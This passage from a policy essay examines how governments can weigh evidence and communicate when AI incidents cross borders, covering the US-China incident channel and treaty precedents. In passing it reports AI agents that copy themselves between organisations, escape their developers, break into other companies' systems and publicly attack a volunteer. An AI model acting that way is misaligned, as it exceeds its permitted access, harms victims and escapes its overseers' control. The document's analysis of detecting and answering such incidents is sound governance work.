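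Suppose state A is considering sanctions on the laboratory. If the claim is false, sanctions cost $600 million in lost trade and retaliation. If it is true, they prevent $200 million of further damage. The claim must therefore be at least 75 per cent likely (600/800) to justify sanctions. It meets that threshold if the two firms examined the disks (87 per cent) but not if they only reread the accuser's extracts (66 per cent).

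The same method covers the other usual responses. The cost ratios below are again invented, and a government would have to estimate its own.

| Act | *C* to *M* | Threshold | Enough evidence in the port case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | 1 to 19 | 5% | Yes, from the start |
| Ban on government purchases | 2 to 3 | 40% | Yes, even if the firms only reread extracts |
| Sanctions | 3 to 1 | 75% | Only if the firms had the disks |
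| Retaliation, such as disabling the laboratory's servers | 19 to 1 | 95% | No |

To meet a 95 per cent threshold for retaliation, state A would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. Even then, up to one in twenty retaliatory attacks could hit an innocent party, which many people would consider too many.

Governments are tempted to leave out costs that fall on others. A ban on a foreign model looks cheap to a ministry that doesn't pay the higher price of the alternative, and cheaper still if a domestic company gains from it. For warnings, *C* should also include the loss of users' attention. If agencies warn about every claim with at least a 5 per cent chance of being true, up to 19 out of 20 warnings will be false alarms, and users will stop reading them.

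China's July 2026 warning about Claude Code easily passes this test. Upgrading was a small burden for users, and others had already proved that the hidden code existed. The American threat of sanctions over Moonshot's alleged distillation is harder to justify because Washington had published no evidence when it made the threat. It may have had good evidence in private, but other governments deciding whether to join in could rely only on what they had seen.

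### When waiting is dangerous

Gathering proof takes time that a fast-moving AI incident may not allow. Suppose an agent is copying itself from one organisation to another, and the number of victims doubles every twelve hours. If ten organisations are affected when a laboratory starts a three-day analysis, 640 will be affected by the time it finishes. A government that followed the rules of evidence by waiting for the result would not act until then.

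According to Gomez and colleagues, raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and its effects. The third condition is common in AI. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen its model's weights without ever learning what the thief did with them.

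The threshold formula partly supports the objection. Rapid spread increases *M*, which lowers the probability at which acting makes sense, but only for actions that stop the spread. Blocking addresses, changing passwords and shutting down infected machines can protect the next victim. Sanctions and retaliation mostly can't, because the copies are already outside the laboratory, and an apology or compensation is worth as much next month. Urgency is therefore a good reason to act on weak evidence when containing an incident, but not when assigning blame.

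State A can ask state B for help before it knows who is responsible. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and can't simply answer that it knows nothing. The European view in Chen and colleagues is that a state must also at least stop a harmful operation that is still passing through its networks, whoever started it.

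Reversible precautions can still do lasting damage. A two-week ban can ruin a small company, and customers may remember the suspicion long after officials have dropped it. Nvidia's H20 chip remains under suspicion, for example, because China's regulator has neither supported nor withdrawn the suspicion it raised in 2025. A government that acts on weak evidence can limit this damage by setting an end date and stating what evidence would lead it to lift the measure sooner. In the port case, state A could block the suspect addresses for fourteen days, publish the reason, and withhold the laboratory's name until someone outside state A's intelligence service has examined the disks.

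## Bringing a claim to the other government and to third countries

In the port case, state A has blocked the suspect addresses and two neutral firms have examined the disks. State A now has to decide whom to tell. It can raise the matter privately with state B, publish its claim alone, publish it with allies, or hand the case to a body that state B accepts.

A private approach to state B can take minutes, protects sources, and lets state B fix a fault without public humiliation. But third countries learn nothing from it, and a guilty laboratory gets time to delete records. State A can at least protect its credibility by leaving a hash of its evidence with a neutral government before contacting state B. If state A later publishes the evidence, everyone can use the hash to check that it didn't alter it.

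Publishing alone is almost as fast, and the accuser controls the wording, but its credibility depends entirely on what it publishes. Publishing alone also lets the accused state complain about procedure. On 12 March 2018 Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain the Salisbury poisoning. Russia's foreign minister replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a formal request. Moscow could then argue about the deadline, which had no bearing on what the poison was.

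Support from allies gives a claim more weight but takes time to get. Microsoft disclosed in early March 2021 that hackers were breaking into its Exchange email software, and the United States and its allies blamed China on 19 July, four and a half months later. Their statements still differed. The United States and Britain blamed the Chinese state, the European Union referred to attacks from Chinese territory, and NATO only acknowledged what some of its members had said. Each additional ally gives a country outside the alliance little more reason to believe the claim unless that ally examined the evidence itself.

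The most persuasive finding is one from a body that the accused state has accepted, but no such body exists for AI incidents. Such findings are also usually the slowest to arrive. The OPCW took more than nine years to name the culprit in the chemical attack at Kafr Zeita. The accuser also loses control of the case and may end up with no finding at all.

A government can combine these options. It can warn possible victims at once without naming a suspect, put its questions to the respondent privately with a ten-day deadline, and then publish the claim with the answer. This adds little delay and leaves the respondent no grounds to complain that it wasn't asked.

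### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced an agreement within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

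The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It establishes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly identical, but it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese version uses "AI", and gives the next exchange as "by" November rather than "in" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

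Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The Chinese text doesn't either. Stan also reported that the original American proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, who decides what amounts to such a threat is disputed. Its writer thought Beijing would resist a threshold that one side could set alone.

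Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because somebody has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, the Pentagon said. Whoever answers also has to understand the message. At AI talks in Geneva in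 May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. This time, the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can set up a channel, but they are the wrong people to read an agent's logs during an overnight alert.

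Chinese commentators have asked for more detail too. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary channel, wanted the November talks to settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying there had been too little time in September to settle specifics. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, published an essay complaining that the lack of a clear public agenda has let the United States shape much of the discussion.

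It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. When Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports nothing from him about the channel. On 24 November the caption of a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result from a separate session or said the channel was open. The two presidents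 are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A warning is not an accusation

A government could use such a channel to admit that one of its models has escaped and may reach the other country, or to allege that one of the other country's models has attacked it. The recipient will probably deny an accusation of that kind. Bessent's account suggests a channel for admissions. According to EconoTimes, he wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when "its models" cause or suffer a serious incident. Yuyuan Tantian's main example is also a model that escapes or gets out of control. Governments have so far made accusations by other means. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a television interview that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

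A government has a reason to warn the other side if it fears that an accident will be mistaken for an attack. Suppose admitting an escape would cost a government $50 million in embarrassment and lost sales, and being taken for the attacker would cost it $1 billion. If a warning would prevent the misunderstanding, it is worth sending whenever the chance that the escape would otherwise be discovered and mistaken for an attack is above 5 per cent. So governments will probably report escapes that have reached foreign computers and keep quiet about near misses inside a laboratory.

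The other government may suspect that the warning is a cover story for a deliberate attack. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is evidence of an accident, since an attacker would seldom send one. A warning that arrives after the victim has traced the attack is much weaker evidence.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Shanghai company in July instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have had nothing to report for more than a week, because OpenAI itself didn't know about the break-in. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the wider problem that developers see most hazards before anyone else but have the least incentive to report them.

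The victim in Shanghai would have needed to ask, without making an accusation, "These addresses attacked us on Saturday. Are they yours?" A channel could carry such questions if both governments agreed that asking one alleges nothing and that answering is not an admission of guilt. Accusations would be better sent through ordinary diplomats, because officials who are blamed every time they answer the phone will soon stop answering it.

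Some incidents fit none of these messages. The Huxiu commentary recounts a CNN report from September that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst stopped it. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, this may be the kind of misunderstanding that both governments most need to prevent, even though no model escaped or attacked anybody. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both sides intend to sign a separate agreement on crisis communication between their armed forces, and such incidents may belong there.

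### Early notification after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and adopted it that September. The Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it on the first day.

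A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. It must give the accident's time, place and nature, then send what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. It can contact the affected states directly or go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country names a contact point that is available around the clock. Reporting other accidents is voluntary, which lets governments keep quiet about accidents involving nuclear weapons.

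Governments could agree on this quickly because it involves reporting facts about an accident without assigning blame. They also knew that their neighbours' instruments would probably detect a large release anyway. Japanese authorities were in touch with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake off Fukushima in March 2011.

The convention has worked less well when the responsible state could hope to avoid being identified. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident. In 2019, Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify did not apply, because the levels in Europe were far too low to be dangerous.

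The US-China channel needs most of what the nuclear accident notification convention has: a trigger for notification, a list of facts to send and a contact point that is always open. Other countries would find it harder to detect an AI incident than fallout from a reactor. An agent that attacks a foreign server leaves traces there, but stolen weights cross a border without setting off anything like the radiation alarms at Forsmark, Sweden, after Chernobyl.

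### Two complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state with a complaint can ask for a consultative meeting of all members under Article V, or take the complaint to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI.

Cuba was the first to use the formal meeting. On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government aircraft release a mist over the island. In December farmers in the province below found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops. The United States said the pilot had released smoke so the airliner would see him. Cuba took its case to the United Nations in April 1997 and in June asked for a meeting, which the members held in Geneva over three days in August.

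Most of the dozen or so governments that sent written comments saw no link between the flight and the insects, which had already spread to other Caribbean islands. North Korea sided with Cuba. In December the British diplomat who chaired the process reported that the members could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was complex and so much time had passed. The participants broadly considered Cuba's hearing fair, but nobody had collected insects from the fields while the evidence was fresh. Natural spread was also a good explanation for the insects, so an investigation might well have cleared the United States.

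In June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States openly acknowledged funding laboratories there and described the work as disease control and safe storage. Russia's documents confirmed the funding. To show a military purpose, Russia relied partly on an American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes. That patent is no better as evidence than American talk of tracking chips was against Nvidia's H20.

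The members met in September and could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry made up of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States. On 2 November the proposal received two of the nine votes it needed, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

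The abstentions are the most informative part of the result, because they show that governments with no stake in the quarrel were unwilling to endorse either the charge or the way of investigating it. Both complaints stalled because the convention offers the accuser a meeting of governments instead of the investigation it needs. An AI dialogue limited to exchanging views would have the same weakness. But a true complaint would have stalled too, so Russia's charge is discredited by its poor evidence rather than by the failure of the procedure.

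### The inspection nobody has asked for

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only within twelve hours and by a three-quarters majority. Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state can cover equipment and switch off computers unrelated to the charge.

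No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. An accuser has to name a location and stake its reputation on what inspectors find there. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof in 40 per cent of true cases. If they find nothing, the probability of a violation falls only to 58 per cent, but newspapers will report that the accused state is innocent. The accuser may also face an inspection in return. Governments have found less risky methods. Britain, for example, invited the OPCW to Salisbury, on its own territory.

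Some defenders argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries it out. That could be true, but a power unused for so long becomes harder to use, because the first request would look like a grave escalation. Rare, dramatic inspections would work even worse for AI, because a laboratory can delete a model in minutes. Routine annual checks on both sides would let inspectors visit without implying guilt.

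### Which incidents deserve a call

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed answer to the question of thresholds. They propose eight criteria for sorting AI incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that merit sharing information ("alert") and those that need neither ("discard"). The criteria, slightly simplified, ask:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do the rules exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
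3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. Is the harm of a recognised type, and severe?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Is there irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

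A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm. The case of OpenAI's escaped agents would qualify for escalation on this basis. The list omits intent because investigators can rarely establish it in the first hours. The World Health Organization likewise wants to hear of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Omitting intent suits a warning channel because governments can share the facts before they argue about blame.

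The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The cyberattacks with Claude Code that Anthropic blamed on China; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites that fed propaganda into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work |
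| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India, where AI's role was unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The exercise is useful, but it is a weak test because the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, with no independent list of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The severity results are also puzzling, because the deepfakes and the psychological harm counted as severe once the researchers added up many small cases, yet neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

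The criteria pose a further difficulty for rivals because they take the attribution as given, and three of the five escalated cases involve accusations against China or Russia. They can help a government decide whether to make a call, but not whether the recipient is guilty. They would also discard the near-boarding of the Chinese ship wherever the rules exclude military uses.

Two governments could start with measurable thresholds. European rules for banks, which Gomez and colleagues cite, include thresholds of more than 100,000 affected clients and more than 24 hours of disruption. California's law sets some of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the governments opened a channel only after harm on that scale, it would be too late for a warning.

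### Who should judge

In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), John Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of experts from companies, universities and other private bodies to investigate major cyberattacks. It would have no government members, and it would work with victims, publish its findings and invite criticism. Microsoft, which paid for the study, proposed a similar body, modelled on the IAEA, that would also include government experts, but nobody has set up either one.

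Leaving states out of the consortium prevents a government from vetoing a finding against itself, but it also means that no government has promised to cooperate. The consortium could examine a victim's disks but couldn't make a laboratory share its logs. Many of the most capable AI experts also work for the companies under suspicion or their competitors, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. A Brazilian official might still believe a report signed by Chinese, American and Indian specialists, especially if the same group had already found against companies in each of those countries.

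The Just Security article on testing Chinese models recommends joint assessments by allied institutes. These have the advantage of already taking place, as when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together within days. But Beijing has no reason to accept an adverse finding from such a project when the article recommending it also calls for efforts to "degrade" Chinese developers. Other countries can accept the parts they can reproduce on downloaded weights.

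Dong Ting, the Tsinghua professor, wants rivals to design the tests together. A developer would find it hard to dismiss a failure on a test that its own government helped to write, and third countries would have little reason to doubt a result that both rivals signed. But each side might veto every question its own models could fail. The two governments could avoid this by letting each side write half of the tasks, with no power to remove the other's, and running all the tasks on models from both countries. Some tests would have to be left out, since neither government will show the other how it checks for help with biological weapons. Even a fair test also cannot establish what an agent did in a past incident.

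Chatham House proposes using the technical reputation of Britain's AISI to make it a trusted evaluator for other countries. AISI has disclosed attacks by American models, which is good evidence of its honesty. But if it found fault with a Chinese model, Beijing would probably point to AISI's ties to Washington and American companies. Such a finding would be harder to dismiss if a partner such as Singapore's AI safety institute had an equal say over methods and publication.

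| Who judges | Would the respondent accept an adverse finding? | Would third countries? |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium without states | Probably not, and it need not open its logs | Many would, if the experts come from rival countries |
| Allied institutes | No | Allies would; others only where they can repeat the tests |
| Rivals who design tests together | Probably, on the points they agreed to test | Yes |
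| Britain's AISI | An American company might; a Chinese one probably not | More readily than a purely American finding |

American politics would probably lead Washington to reject an adverse finding from an international body, whatever the finding's quality. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China speaks more favorably of international rules but has not offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. A modest agreement looks more achievable, in which the two governments would choose two laboratories for each incident from a list they had drawn up in advance.

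### A credible claim and a credible reply

State A's claim about the port might read like the example below, which uses invented names and figures. State A sends the letter privately, then publishes it with the reply ten days later.

> Between 3 and 5 March someone entered the computers of our largest port and copied 40,000 shipping records. The port closed for six hours. Nobody was hurt. We think it very likely (80 to 95 per cent) that an AI agent run by Laboratory L did this, using version 4.1 of the Northlight model. We do not know whether anyone at L intended it, and we do not allege that your government ordered it. Two security firms, from countries C and D, examined the port's original disks, and both found connections from servers that L rents. We attach their full reports, the addresses, the times and the hashes of the disks. A tester then ran Northlight 4.1 on a copy of the network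 twenty times, and it broke in by the same route in fourteen. Another developer's model did so in seven. Somebody else could have taken over L's servers, and we cannot explain why the traffic stopped for eleven hours on 4 March. We have withheld the names of port employees. Our estimate uses no secret evidence. A company in our country competes with L, but it took no part in this work. We ask you to preserve L's records for those three days and let the two firms examine them, or propose other firms. We ask for an answer within ten days. Our block on the addresses ends on 20 March unless new evidence justifies extending it. Proof that someone else controlled the servers would change our view, and we would publish the correction in the same place as this claim.

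State B's reply is credible if it admits what it can't honestly dispute, makes denials that others can test, and gives outsiders access to the records:

> We accept that someone entered the port's network and that some of the traffic came from two servers that L rents. We do not yet know whether one of L's agents sent it. L denies that any employee ordered a break-in, and its staff will answer the firms' questions about this. On the day your letter arrived, L copied its logs and the model that was running. We attach the hashes and have left a second set with country C. L ran 212 agents on those servers that week and has complete records for 205. Logging failed for the other seven, and L is looking for the cause. Both firms may examine the records at L's offices from 20 March, ask for more, and publish without our approval. L may remove only customers' names and the model's weights, and the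 firms will state whether anything it removed affects their conclusions. We dispute that the servers were running version 4.1. They were running 4.0, so we ask that your tester repeat the experiment with that version, which L will supply. L has suspended agents of this type until the firms report. It stands to lose contracts over this, so we ask you to rely on the records rather than on our word. If they show that the agent was L's, L will say so publicly and help the port repair its systems.
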